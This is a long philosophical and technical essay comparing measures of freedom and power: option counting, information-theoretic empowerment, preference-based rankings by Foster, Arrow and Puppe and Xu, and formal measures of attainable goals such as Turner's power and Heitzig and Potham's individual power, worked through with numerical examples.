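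Theories of preference must also settle how finely to describe options. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, imagines Tom, who would take an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear, and a pear over an apple. These preferences are circular unless we treat "the apple when the alternative is an orange" and "the apple when the alternative is a pear" as different options. Describing every fruit this way turns three options into six, although the fruits themselves are the same. Sugden's test is whether it is credible that Tom values the two apples differently.

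Rommeswinkel accepts Sugden's point that every measure of freedom has to divide up the world. He lets the policy maker choose the partition, which groups outcomes that count as the same, by deciding which differences are relevant for each player. In the Montgomery bus example, a passenger whom the driver has passed by can walk to work and arrive late. One policy maker might treat this as a different outcome from walking in the first place, while another might consider the delay negligible.

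How finely outcomes are described can change the measured freedom a great deal. Suppose the driver never stops, and that a third of passengers walk at once, a third wait and then walk, and a third wait and then give up the trip. The passengers' freedom is 1.58 bits if walking after a delay counts as a different outcome from walking at once, and 0.92 bits if it doesn't. If a policy maker thinks the outcomes are all the same for the driver, the driver's measured freedom is zero, whatever drivers do.

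### Doors, coin flips and goals

Empowerment depends on the partition in the same way. Suppose a person can reliably set a door at any of eight angles, one of which is shut. If the state includes only whether the door is open or shut, the person has 1 bit of empowerment. If it includes the angle, the person has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, although neither the door nor the person has changed.

Splitting states into finer ones can never lower channel capacity, but it may raise one situation's score more than another's and so reverse their order. For example, the room with the eight-angle door scores 1 bit if we record only whether a door is open or shut, and 3 bits if we record its angle. A room with two doors, each of which latches either fully open or shut, scores 2 bits either way, so recording angles moves it from first place to second.

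Describing states in more detail doesn't always increase empowerment. If we add the result of a coin toss in the next room to the description, the eight possible end states become sixteen. A count of possible end states would double, but empowerment is still 3 bits because the toss doesn't depend on what the person does.

This holds only if the coin has no effect on what the person's actions do. The box that rewires itself at random before each press gives 0 bits to someone who can't see the wires. If the end state also includes the wiring, the capacity rises to 1 bit, because the lamp and the wires together show which button the person pressed. The person still can't choose which lamp lights, so a fuller description can create empowerment that is useless to someone who cares only about the lamps.

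Channel capacity deals better with another puzzle about individuation. Garnett describes a footballer who, with one kick, scores a goal, scores a penalty, wins the match and relieves the fans. Philosophers disagree about whether this is one action or at least four, but empowerment is the same either way. If the player can score or miss at will, the kick provides 1 bit, and the other descriptions add nothing because they follow from the first. The same is true of long chains of consequences, as when someone pulls a trigger, kills an archduke and starts a world war.

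This has a drawback. Garnett points out that a player whose team is four goals behind in the last minute can score but cannot win, so scoring and winning must be different liberties. Channel capacity gives the player 1 bit whether or not the goal would win the match.

### Where should the subdivision stop?

Carter avoids endless subdivision by treating space and time as a grid of finite cells, small enough for the movements we want to measure. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, defends this with the example of a museum that opens only on weekdays. Someone who wants to know on which days Alex can visit should count days. Alex is free to visit on five days and prevented on two, so Steiner's formula gives 5/7, or 0.71. To account for lunchtime closing, we would count hours instead. If the museum is open for seven hours each weekday, the formula gives 35/168, or 0.21.

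Garnett objects that Carter's only reason for making the cells finite is that the sum would otherwise be impossible. He proposes counting at the finest level the person can control, so a person with more precise control has more options. Nobody can move an arm along a path specified down to the last subatomic particle, so nobody has the liberty to do so, and such movements don't belong in the total.

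Noise limits empowerment in a similar way. Suppose a door swings through 80 degrees. A person can aim for any angle from 5 to 75 degrees, but the door is equally likely to end up anywhere within 5 degrees of the aim. Eight aims spaced 10 degrees apart never lead to the same angle, and adding aims in between doesn't raise the capacity. The person's empowerment is therefore log₂ 8, or 3 bits, even if we record the angle to a millionth of a degree. Someone ten times as precise, who can aim for any angle from 0.5 to 79.5 degrees, has log₂ 80, or 6.32 bits.

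Jung and colleagues suggest that the noise they added to their simulations can represent the limited precision of an agent's actions or sensors. An engineer can measure that precision in a physical robot, but in an otherwise deterministic simulation the designer has to choose the amount of noise, and that choice also sets how finely the states are divided.

Huseynli argues that Garnett's proposal still requires us to choose a unit. An ordinary person who darts in and out of Hyde Park might be there for three seconds, and the sprinter Usain Bolt for two. To compare their freedom, we would need a common unit, and Huseynli thinks we would have to pick the smallest one that interests us, as Carter does. Channel capacity offers a way around this objection, because we can record both people's movements equally finely and let each person's imprecision limit their score, as with the two people at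 the door.

Empowerment, however, matches only part of Garnett's proposal. He counts both clumsiness and ignorance as limits on freedom, so a prisoner who doesn't know the combination of the cell's lock is not at liberty to open it. Ignorance doesn't lower channel capacity as clumsiness does, which is why the door with 10,000 possible codes scored a full bit.

Huseynli also thinks that the choice of unit is fairly harmless because it is hard to manipulate. A free man with a broken thumb is freer than a prisoner in a straitjacket who can move only a thumb, and we would need a unit as large as the galaxy to make them equal. This argument is convincing when one person can do vastly more than another, but less so in closer cases like the two rooms, whose ranking reversed between two ordinary descriptions. Limited precision keeps the total finite, but it doesn't settle whether the angle of a door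 matters.

### Options that are hard to tell apart

Noise also allows empowerment to improve on counting when options are similar. Suppose a traveller can take a train, a red car or a blue car, and the output is a sensor's reading of the vehicle. The capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if the sensor always distinguishes the colours, and 1 bit if it never does, because the two cars then count as one option.

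Now suppose the sensor never confuses a car with the train but misreads the colour of a car a quarter of the time. Taken alone, the two cars form a channel like the box with two unreliable buttons. The uncertainty left by the misreading is 0.81 bits, so the capacity is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. If q is the probability that the traveller takes a car, and we divide it equally between the two cars, the mutual information for all three vehicles is

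I = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) + 0.19q

The first two terms give the information about whether the traveller took a car or the train. The last term adds the 0.19 bits about colour, which are available only when the traveller takes a car. The total is highest, at 1.00 + 0.10 = 1.10 bits, when q is about 0.53.

The effective number of options gives the same answer more quickly. The cars amount to 2 to the power 0.19, or 1.14 options, and the train adds one more because the sensor never confuses it with a car. The logarithm of 2.14 is 1.10. Other rates of misreading give these results:

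| How often the sensor misreads the colour | Effective number of cars | Capacity with the train (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 1.44 | 1.29 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| 50% (pure guessing) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sensor's resolution therefore acts as an implicit, graded measure of similarity. Counting ranks a choice between the train and the red car equally with a choice between the two cars, but if the sensor misreads a quarter of colours, the first choice gives the traveller 1 bit of empowerment and the second only 0.19.

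But how easily outcomes can be told apart may not reflect how much they differ in what matters. Suppose a patient can pick up either of two vials that look the same, one containing medicine and the other poison. If the output is what the patient sees immediately afterwards, the capacity is 0 bits. Two vials of the same medicine with different labels would give 1 bit.

With a longer horizon, the patient's sensations differ between the medicine and the poison, so the capacity rises to 1 bit. But the patient still doesn't know which vial is which, so this score includes a choice the patient can't make on purpose.

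The treatment of the cars is also not fully satisfactory, because it depends on how well the traveller sees colour. A traveller with perfect colour vision gets 1.58 bits from the three vehicles and one who sees no colour gets 1 bit, although both can make exactly the same journeys. A designer could blur the colours so that the cars count as nearly one option, but the same blur might make a red warning light indistinguishable from a green one.

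### Who decides which differences count?

In the original version of empowerment, the agent's sensors determine how finely states are described. This rule suits a bacterium or a robot that has to act on its own readings, but when used to measure a person's freedom, it has the defect shown in the vial example.

Rommeswinkel faces a similar choice. He notes that Ahlert, who also studies freedom in game forms, distinguishes social states by whether people perceive them as different. Rommeswinkel instead treats the distinction as a normative question for the policy maker, who can count the two vials as different and the two cars as the same, whatever they look like. This approach requires someone to make that judgement, and it doesn't allow for degrees of difference between outcomes.

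In simulations, the designer usually decides how finely states are described by choosing what the state includes. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a taxi on a grid of 25 cells. The state consists of the taxi's position, the passenger's location (one of four stops or inside the taxi) and one of four destinations, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. Empowerment rises near a waiting passenger because picking the passenger up leads to new states. They present this as the agent discovering important places without any reward, but it depends on the designers having included the passenger in the state. If the state included only the taxi's position, picking up the passenger would not change it, and the stop would lose the extra empowerment.

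An agent can also learn part of the description. Klyubin and colleagues proposed a "context automaton", a device with limited memory that compresses an agent's past actions and sensor readings into a few contexts. They search for the automaton whose contexts raise average empowerment the most. For the box that rewires itself, a useful context would be whether the indicator shows straight or crossed wires, since a person who checks it first can choose the lamp. The search discards distinctions that don't affect what the agent can control, even if they matter in other ways.

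Learned representations of text involve a similar judgement. In Song and colleagues' method, the network that converts texts into lists of numbers determines which texts count as alike. If it gave almost the same numbers to "the left vial is safe" and "the left vial is unsafe", the estimate would treat a vital difference as minor.

A designer has to decide where the agent ends, as well as how to divide the states. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can measure a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, only relative to a frame. A frame specifies the boundary between the system and its surroundings, the variables we use to trace causes, what counts as pursuing a goal and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The paper borrows Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we might treat as part of the person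 or as part of the world, depending on the activity.

The boundary between agent and environment can change empowerment even if the outcomes are described in the same way. Suppose the box is perfectly wired but a person's finger slips onto the wrong button one time in ten. If the action is the press, the slip happens inside the agent and the capacity is 1 bit. If the action is the attempt to press a particular button, the slip is noise in the channel and the capacity is 0.53 bits.

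Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument requires. They argue philosophically, leave a formal proof to later work, and suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain behaviour. There can be good reasons for choosing a particular frame even though the choice affects the answer. An engineer testing the box should start from the press, because the person's tremor is not a fault in the box. A doctor treating the tremor should start from the attempt, since otherwise a successful treatment would appear to give the patient no additional control.

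## Can counting be repaired with a range of possible preferences?

Several economists have tried to avoid both the mistake of counting options that nobody would take and the mistake of judging a set only by one person's favourite. On their view, an option adds to freedom if someone might prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding a rotten apple to a good one gives no more freedom, but adding a second possible career may give a lot more.

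The idea is older than Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who like a menu at least as much as any part of it, and who may like two menus combined better than either one alone. Someone with a single fixed preference would never like the combined menu better than both, because its best option is already in one of them. Kreps showed that these rankings of menus make sense if people are uncertain about their future tastes.

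Foster applies this to Jill, the graduate choosing a career. If she is sure to like civil engineering at least as much as teaching, adding the option to teach doesn't increase her freedom if she can already be an engineer. If she might come to prefer teaching, having both options gives her more freedom than having either one alone.

### Who might want the option?

The possible preferences can belong to different people. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, mention a person's own conflicting points of view, the preferences of everyone in their society, and the preferences that a reasonable person could have. Kreps's uncertain future tastes belong with the first. Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On preference and freedom*, favour the preferences of a reasonable person, as did Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*.

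Suppose Jill's village bans women from engineering. If she is certain that she will never want to be an engineer, the ban doesn't reduce her freedom on the first reading. It does reduce her freedom if we consider the preferences of the whole village and some of its women want the job. But if every woman there gave up the idea long ago, the village's preferences give the same result as Jill's. The ban then reduces her freedom only on the reasonable-person reading, since a woman could reasonably want to be an engineer even if nobody in the village does.

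### Effective freedom

Foster's effective freedom ranking uses a list of preference orders the person might turn out to have. Set A offers at least as much effective freedom as set B if, under every order on the list, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B. The best option in each set may differ from one order to the next.

His example is Kamala, a Bollywood fan. On some nights she wants dancing and no fights, and on other nights she wants the opposite. She can see a musical, an action film, or a mixed film with as many fights as dances. The table shows how much she would enjoy the best film in each set, using Foster's numbers:

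| Films available | Dance mood | Fight mood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Musical, mixed | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Mixed, action | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Musical, action | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 3 | 4 |

One set offers more effective freedom than another if it is at least as good in both of Kamala's moods and better in one. Her moods rank the three films in opposite orders, so no film on its own offers more effective freedom than another. But the musical and the action film together offer more than either one paired with the mixed film. Adding the mixed film to the musical and the action film gives her no more effective freedom, although counting would treat it as a third option.

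This ranking violates all three of Pattanaik and Xu's original axioms. For example, it leaves the musical and the action film unranked when each is the only film available, which violates indifference between no-choice situations. It still satisfies the half of the independence axiom about adding options, which Foster considers fundamental.

It also assumes that Kamala learns her mood before she picks a film. If she has to book a week ahead, she may want the mixed film, because it is the only one she would not dislike in either mood. For such cases, Sen suggested a stricter ranking that places set A above set B only if some single option in A is at least as good as everything in B under every possible preference. This ranking can't compare the set of all three films with the set of just the musical and the action film, so it also gives no value to adding the mixed film. Foster concludes that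 the right ranking depends on when the uncertainty ends.

### Arrow's average

Effective freedom can't rank a cinema that shows the musical and the mixed film against one that shows the mixed film and the action film. The first is better when Kamala wants dancing and the second when she wants fights. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a usable concept of freedom had to rank every pair of sets, and in 1995 he proposed to do so with probabilities:

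V(A) = Σ pⱼ uⱼ(A)

Here pⱼ is the probability that the person will have preference j, and uⱼ(A) is the value of the best option in A under that preference. The last column of Kamala's table gives this score if her moods are equally likely. The musical and the mixed film together score 2.5, while the mixed film and the action film together score 1.5. If the probability of the dance mood falls below 3/8, the second pair scores higher.

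No such reversal can happen when effective freedom ranks two sets. Foster points out that Arrow's comparison holds for all probabilities exactly when the effective freedom ranking makes the same comparison.

Arrow's measure violates the adding half of independence. The musical and the action film each score 0 alone, but adding the mixed film to each breaks the tie. This is reasonable, because the mixed film saves Kamala from a worse evening if her only alternative was the musical.

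The measure can also handle near-duplicates, which effective freedom can't. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want a train or a car, and values the one they want at 10 and the other at 0. A car in their favourite colour is worth 1 more, even when they want a train, and the favourite is equally likely to be red or blue. The red car alone scores 5.5. Adding the blue car raises the score by 0.5, while adding the train instead raises it by 4.75. Effective freedom shows an increase in both cases but not its size.

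These answers require both probabilities and values, which are hard to find separately. A mood with probability ½ and values of 5 and −3 contributes as much to the average as one with probability ¼ and values of 10 and −6. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard models of flexibility can't distinguish tastes from beliefs about how likely those tastes are. He addresses this by observing how choices between menus vary with outside circumstances. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, show that people's choices between menus and their later choices from those menus together determine the probabilities, if people correctly anticipate what they will choose. Either method could help with Kamala's moods, but neither can measure how likely a reasonable person is to want something.

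Arrow (2006), in *Freedom and Social Choice*, still "mildly" supported the view of freedom as flexibility. Valvassori Bolgȇ (2025), in *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Pluralism*, uses Arrow's formula to compare education systems when pupils don't yet know which of two occupations they will prefer. In this model, a society with two kinds of school has higher welfare than a society with one. The pupils' preferences also depend on their schooling, which makes their freedom harder to measure in advance. If a school teaches its pupils to want the job it trains them for, their past options partly determine which preferences we should consider.

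### From one preference to all of them

If the person can have only one preference, effective freedom and Arrow's measure both become the indirect utility ranking, which compares sets only by their best options. If every order of preference is possible, effective freedom becomes ranking by inclusion, since any option missing from a set might be the person's favourite, while Arrow's measure can become counting.

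To see how, suppose there are n options and every strict order of them is equally likely. Score each option by its rank, with n for the best and 1 for the worst. A set of k options then occupies k random places among the n ranks. The other n − k options fall into k + 1 gaps: one above the set's best option, one below its worst, and the rest in between. On average, each gap contains (n − k)/(k + 1) options, so the expected rank of the best option in the set is

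n − (n − k)/(k + 1) = k(n + 1)/(k + 1)

This depends on which options are in the set only through their number. With 12 options on the whole list, the results are:

| Options in the set | Expected rank of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.50 |
| 2 | 8.67 |
| 3 | 9.75 |
| 6 | 11.14 |
| 12 | 12.00 |

Basteck and Lojkine's earlier argument for counting also treated every preference order as equally likely, but it scored a menu by the chance that it contains the person's favourite. That chance doubles when a menu grows from three options to six, whereas the expected rank rises by only about a seventh. Equal likelihood therefore supports the ranking of menus that counting produces, but it doesn't determine how much each extra option is worth.

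Foster thinks the collapse shows how unrealistic the assumptions behind counting are. A small departure from them is enough to exclude a bad option. Suppose there are three good jobs, equally likely to be ranked in any order, and a jail sentence that everyone ranks last. One good job alone has an expected rank of 3, where 4 is best. Adding a second good job raises the expected rank of the best available option to 3.67, while adding jail instead leaves it at 3. If one person in a thousand ranks jail first, adding jail to the one good job raises the expected rank by 0.002.

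Effective freedom handles Sen's example of wonderful and awful options almost as well. If everyone prefers each of the three good options to each of the bad ones, any set with a good option ranks above any set without one, and adding bad options to a set that has a good one makes no difference. But a person who has only bad options still gains effective freedom from another bad one if someone might find it the least bad. Sen's complaint about the fourth dreadful option therefore still applies when all the options are bad, which is the case that worried him most.

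### Counting essential alternatives

Puppe and Xu try to count only the options that matter. An option is an essential alternative in a set if removing it reduces the freedom the set offers. Given a list of possible preferences, we can treat an option as essential when it is the best in the set under at least one of them.

Whether an option is essential depends on what else is available. A bus pass may be essential to someone who could otherwise only walk, but inessential once they have a car. Puppe and Xu rule out the reverse, in which an option that is inessential in a small set becomes essential when the set grows.

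This ranking compares sets A and B by counting how many of the essential alternatives in their combined set belong to each. The set with more of them offers more freedom. The result is the cardinality ranking if every option is always essential, and the indirect utility ranking if only one option in each set is ever essential.

The rule excludes dominated options, but it can also rank sets in a circle. Puppe and Xu prove this with six abstract options, which we can picture as tickets for the same evening. One is for a front-row seat at a concert, three are for seats there with different restricted views, and the last two are for a football match and a play. Everyone prefers the front row to a restricted view, but people may differ about everything else.

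| Comparison | Essential alternatives | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Three restricted views against match and play | All five | 3 to 2 |
| Match and play against front row | All three | 2 to 1 |
| Front row against three restricted views | Front row only | 1 to 0 |

The set of restricted views ranks above the set containing the match and the play, which ranks above the front-row seat, which ranks above the restricted views. Because this ranking is circular, a policy maker can't use it to decide which of the three sets offers the most freedom. Pattanaik and Xu's 1998 rule produces the same circle. It counts an option only if it is somebody's favourite in its own set and would still be somebody's favourite if we added it to the other set.

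Effective freedom avoids the circle because it ranks only the last pair. Puppe and Xu show that their own rule avoids circles in general only if the options fall into tiers, so that the essential alternatives in any set are the ones in its highest tier. The tickets don't fit into tiers, because the match would have to share a tier with both the front-row seat and the restricted views, but the front-row seat has to be in a higher tier than the restricted views. A two-tier division works if, for example, a person can say only whether each option is at least as good as the status quo. Puppe and Xu see an "impossibility flavor" in the result and conclude that a ranking needs more information, since theirs ignores how similar options are and how strongly people prefer them.

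Foster's other way of counting never produces a circle. A set's score is the number of options on the whole list that it makes redundant, meaning that under each possible preference the set contains something at least as good. The front-row seat scores 4, because it covers itself and the three restricted views. The three restricted views score 3, and the match and the play together score 2. However, the score depends on options that nobody is offering. If we add three seats at the play that are worse than the original for everybody, the match and the play score 5 and move from last place to first. As with plain counting, anyone who can lengthen the list can change the ranking.

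### Which preferences are admissible?

*Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) explains why many theorists have rejected putting only the person's actual preferences on the list. Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, but a new government bans medical education. Under Puppe and Xu's rule, the ban at first reduces his freedom. If Bob then adjusts to the ban and comes to prefer farming, he counts as equally free with or without it, because farming is now the only essential alternative. The rule therefore implies that the government could restore Bob's freedom by persuading him to prefer farming, even with the ban still in place.

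If the list also includes the preferences of a reasonable person, medicine still counts after Bob has stopped wanting it. But this requires a definition of "reasonable", and Costella finds none that is generally accepted. An objective standard is controversial, and a standard taken from the person's society doesn't protect Jill in a village where everyone has adapted their preferences.

The philosopher Constanze Binder proposed deriving the list from a person's own deeper values. Bob might rank farming first out of family loyalty and medicine first out of a wish to help the sick, so both orders would be admissible. Costella objects that people may not know how each of their values ranks their options, and that outsiders would find this even harder to discover. Her own proposal needs less information. She asks whether rejecting an option lets a person express something by choosing another.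 An unchosen option passes this test if the person can compare it with their favourite, is not indifferent between the two, and does not find it worse in every respect they care about. Medicine would still pass after Bob adapts if his wish to help the sick still gives him a reason to choose it. The proposal protects him only against incomplete adaptation, because medicine would no longer pass if a government changed all of his values.

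Gustafsson (2019) argues in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that if choice has intrinsic value, adding an option does not increase that value when every rational person must prefer the existing options to it. This excludes torture more easily than it excludes an unpopular job, since rational people can want very different lives.

In *Measuring Opportunity*, Sugden doubts that reason can criticise desires at all. He wants to measure people's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general, whatever they currently prefer. But taken to the limit, this means excluding no order of preference, which makes every option essential and turns Puppe and Xu's rule back into plain counting. An official who does exclude some orders has to judge what people may sensibly want. That judgement is hardly neutral, and Garnett argues that liberals need a neutral way to tell whether someone's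 liberty has got worse.

The repair still narrows the dispute, because people who disagree about how good a job is may readily agree that nobody would choose to hop home when they could walk. The remaining disagreement is about unusual preferences, and it matters more for some measures than for others. Suppose one person can have a good job and another can choose between two prison sentences. If everyone would prefer the job, it is the only essential alternative, so the first person scores 1 and the prisoner scores 0. Now suppose we include the preferences of two protesters, each of whom would prefer a different one of the sentences to the job. All three options become essential, so the first person still scores 1 but the prisoner scores 2.

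Effective freedom ranks the job first under the shorter list of preferences and leaves the pair unranked under the longer one. Adding preferences can never reverse a strict ranking, because the preference that made one set better is still on the list. People who disagree about which preferences are reasonable can therefore list all of them and accept whatever comparisons remain. Fewer remain as the list grows, until the only ones left are those in which one set contains the other.

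## Do measures based on attainable goals avoid the flaws of empowerment?

Economists tried to improve on counting options by asking which options somebody might prefer. Researchers on artificial agents have tried something similar, replacing empowerment with measures of which goals an agent or a person could attain. The board of useless switches adds nothing to such a measure, provided that nobody has a goal that involves the switches.

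### Power as average attainable reward

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, examined the claim that capable agents with very different aims would all tend to seek power. They needed a definition of power that didn't depend on any one aim, so they defined it as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their model, a goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. A reward that arrives t steps later counts for γᵗ of its full value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If V(s) is the highest total that an agent starting in state s can collect under R, then

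power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The average runs over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will pick the better one, so its power is 2/3. With k such states, the power is k/(k + 1).

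This closely resembles Arrow's measure, which averages the value of the best option over a person's possible preferences. The formula k/(k + 1) equals the expected rank calculated earlier for counting, divided by n + 1. When nothing distinguishes the states in advance, the score depends only on how many there are.

The score no longer depends only on the number of options when some states are more likely to be valuable than others. Adding a lethal option to three safe ones raises power from 3/4 to 4/5 if death's reward is random like that of any other state, but power stays at 3/4 if every reward function gives death zero. Some reward distributions produce absurd results, such as one that rewards only being shut down and so gives the greatest possible power to an agent that is already shut down.

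Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold for most distributions. They take a distribution and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. One state has more power "for most" distributions if, for any starting distribution, it scores higher in at least half of the reassignments that don't produce a tie. This removes the arbitrary choice of distribution by treating all states as interchangeable, as counting does.

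Turner and colleagues also object to empowerment because it needs an arbitrary horizon and can overlook choices along the way. Suppose two tourists each have two possible activities in the morning and two in the afternoon. The first tourist's morning choice determines the afternoon activity, while the second tourist chooses each freely. End-state empowerment is 1 bit for both, whether the horizon is the morning or the whole day. But if the value of each activity is a random number between 0 and 1, the first tourist can expect a total of 1.23 and the second 1.33. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment based on whole trajectories could handle such cases. It would give the first tourist 1 bit and the second 2 bits.

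Their own measure assumes that the agent always acts in the best possible way. Some course of action would lead you to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win. They offer a variant that relaxes this assumption.

### Individual power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a measure that an AI system could use to protect people's power without knowing what they want. In this approach, a goal is a set of states, so "being in the library" is the set of all states in which the person is in the library. The goal family is the list of goals the person might hold.

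For each goal, the person's capability C is their chance of attaining it if they pursued it. In the version of August 2026, C is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is γ times the average capability in the next state, so delays lower it, and it is 0 if the process has ended without success. Individual power combines the capabilities as

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, over all goals in the goal family

The number ζ determines how much an unreliable goal counts. With ζ = 2, a goal the person would attain half the time counts a quarter as much as a sure goal. The examples below leave out the discount for delay.

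In 2025 Heitzig and Potham chose this form largely for the behaviour it would encourage in an AI system. In 2026 they derived it from axioms, of which the main ones are:

- Neutrality: power depends on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are.
- Independence: a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher.
- Unreachable goals: adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
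- Reliability: shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delay: reducing all capabilities by the same factor never changes a ranking.
- Additivity: a person's powers in two unconnected situations add up.

The first three axioms, together with continuity and the requirement that power rise with each capability, imply that the score depends on a sum with one term per goal. Reliability makes each term curve upwards, delay makes it a power of C, and additivity introduces the logarithm. The formula for C has less support, because six further axioms leave its exact form open and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest one.

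The axioms require ζ to be greater than 1 but don't determine its value. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 because they find it natural that complete control and complete chance should be equally far from zero. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes for sure, the score is log₂ k. If chance picks one of the k outcomes whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k when ζ is 2. But Heitzig and Potham also require every state to belong to some goal, so the person always satisfies at least one goal already and the score can't be negative. Their argument for ζ = 2 therefore relies on a case that this requirement excludes.

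The value of ζ affects rankings. Take Ann, whose two buttons reliably light two lamps, and Carla, whose three original buttons light the intended lamp 80% of the time. If lighting each lamp is a goal, their scores in bits are:

| Measure | Ann | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Individual power, ζ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Carla ranks higher whenever ζ is below about 1.8. Suppose also that one person can pursue any of four goals with a 50% chance of success, while another is certain to attain one goal and can't attain any other. With ζ set to 2, both oddly score 0 bits, although only the first has a choice. If all failures look alike, empowerment gives the first person 1 bit and the second 0.

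Heitzig and Potham also prove that, for a single choice in which every outcome is a goal and the person always takes the best action, individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as high as empowerment. For the box whose buttons light the intended lamp nine times in ten, individual power is log₂ (0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits, and empowerment is 0.53 bits. With a larger ζ, individual power is still at least as high as a version of empowerment with a penalty for unpredictable outcomes. These bounds can fail when people make mistakes, because mistakes reduce individual power but not empowerment.

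### Allowing for ignorance and mistakes

Empowerment gave one bit to a person facing a locked door and 10,000 possible codes, even if the person didn't know which code was right. Individual power can correct this because it uses a model of how the person would act. If the goals are to have the door open and to have it shut, a person who has to guess the code gets the door open with a probability of 0.0001. With ζ = 2, the score is almost exactly 0 bits.

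The same feature puts a limit on the length of a useful menu. Suppose each item on a menu satisfies a different goal, and a person is 11 times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular wrong one. With ζ = 2, the results are:

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 55% | 1.60 | 3.32 |
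| 100 | 10% | 0.00 | 6.64 |

Individual power is highest at 10 items, while empowerment keeps rising as more are added. This partly answers the complaint that measures of freedom ignore the difficulty of choosing. But individual power depends on an accurate model of people's mistakes. A system that underestimates a person's competence will offer too few options, and the measure won't reveal the error.

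### A chain from attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. Imagine an observer who knows the goal family and at first considers every goal equally likely. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the states that follow, or how many bits the observer learns about the goal by watching. They prove that

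floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

The floor comes from individual power. Suppose there are N goals and no course of events satisfies more than one of them. The observer can guess that the person was pursuing whichever goal they attained. This guess is right at least as often as people succeed, and the average success rate is at least 2ᴵ/N. Let e be 1 minus that figure. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain somebody can be if their guesses are wrong no more than a share e of the time. This gives

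floor = log₂ N − [H(e) + e log₂ (N − 1)]

where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If a person can enter any of four rooms without fail, e is 0 and the floor is 2 bits. If they succeed nine times in ten, and ζ is 1, the floor is 1.37 bits. Once the guaranteed success rate is no better than a random guess, the floor is zero. Individual power itself can exceed empowerment, so the chain uses this floor in its place.

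The link between goal revelation and realised influence holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. This would be easy to prove if people chose all their actions in advance, but people also react to events. For example, someone who hopes for rain might smile when it rains, and the weather and the smile together reveal that hope, although the weather alone does not. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore measure realised influence by the directed information from the person's actual behaviour, which counts only the effects of actions on later states. Realised influence equals goal revelation plus any influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effect of flipping switches at random on the way to a room. A person who follows a fixed plan for each goal has no such extra influence, so the two quantities are equal.

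Empowerment is the maximum realised influence over all possible ways of behaving, so realised influence can't exceed it but can be much lower. When the person in the hall can flip the switches but can't open any door, empowerment is 9 bits and the other three quantities are zero.

### The scrambled interface

Goal revelation can also be high when people never get what they want. Suppose a heating control has a "warmer" button and a "cooler" button. Each works nine times in ten, and when either fails, the same error message appears. A success identifies the person's goal, while an error leaves the observer as uncertain as before, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

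Now suppose an electrician swaps the wires and the person goes on pressing the same buttons. Someone who wants warm air gets cold air nine times in ten and never gets warm air. The success rate falls from 90% to zero, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero. Revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can identify the goal as often as before. If the person can do nothing but press one of the two buttons, empowerment is also 0.9 bits before and after the swap.

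Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a rewiring permutes the outcomes of a person's attempts. A measure unaffected by such a permutation cannot guarantee that people attain anything. But the drop to zero occurs only if the person doesn't adapt. Someone who notices the swap can press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again, in which case empowerment should stay the same. Individual power can reflect either situation, depending on whether the behaviour model includes this learning.

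Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a second floor that a company could estimate from records of how people use a system. It needs two figures: the rate P at which people attain the goal they are pursuing, and the average number K of goals that come true, whether or not people intended them. With N goals, K/N is the rate at which a goal would come true by chance. Then

goal revelation ≥ P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

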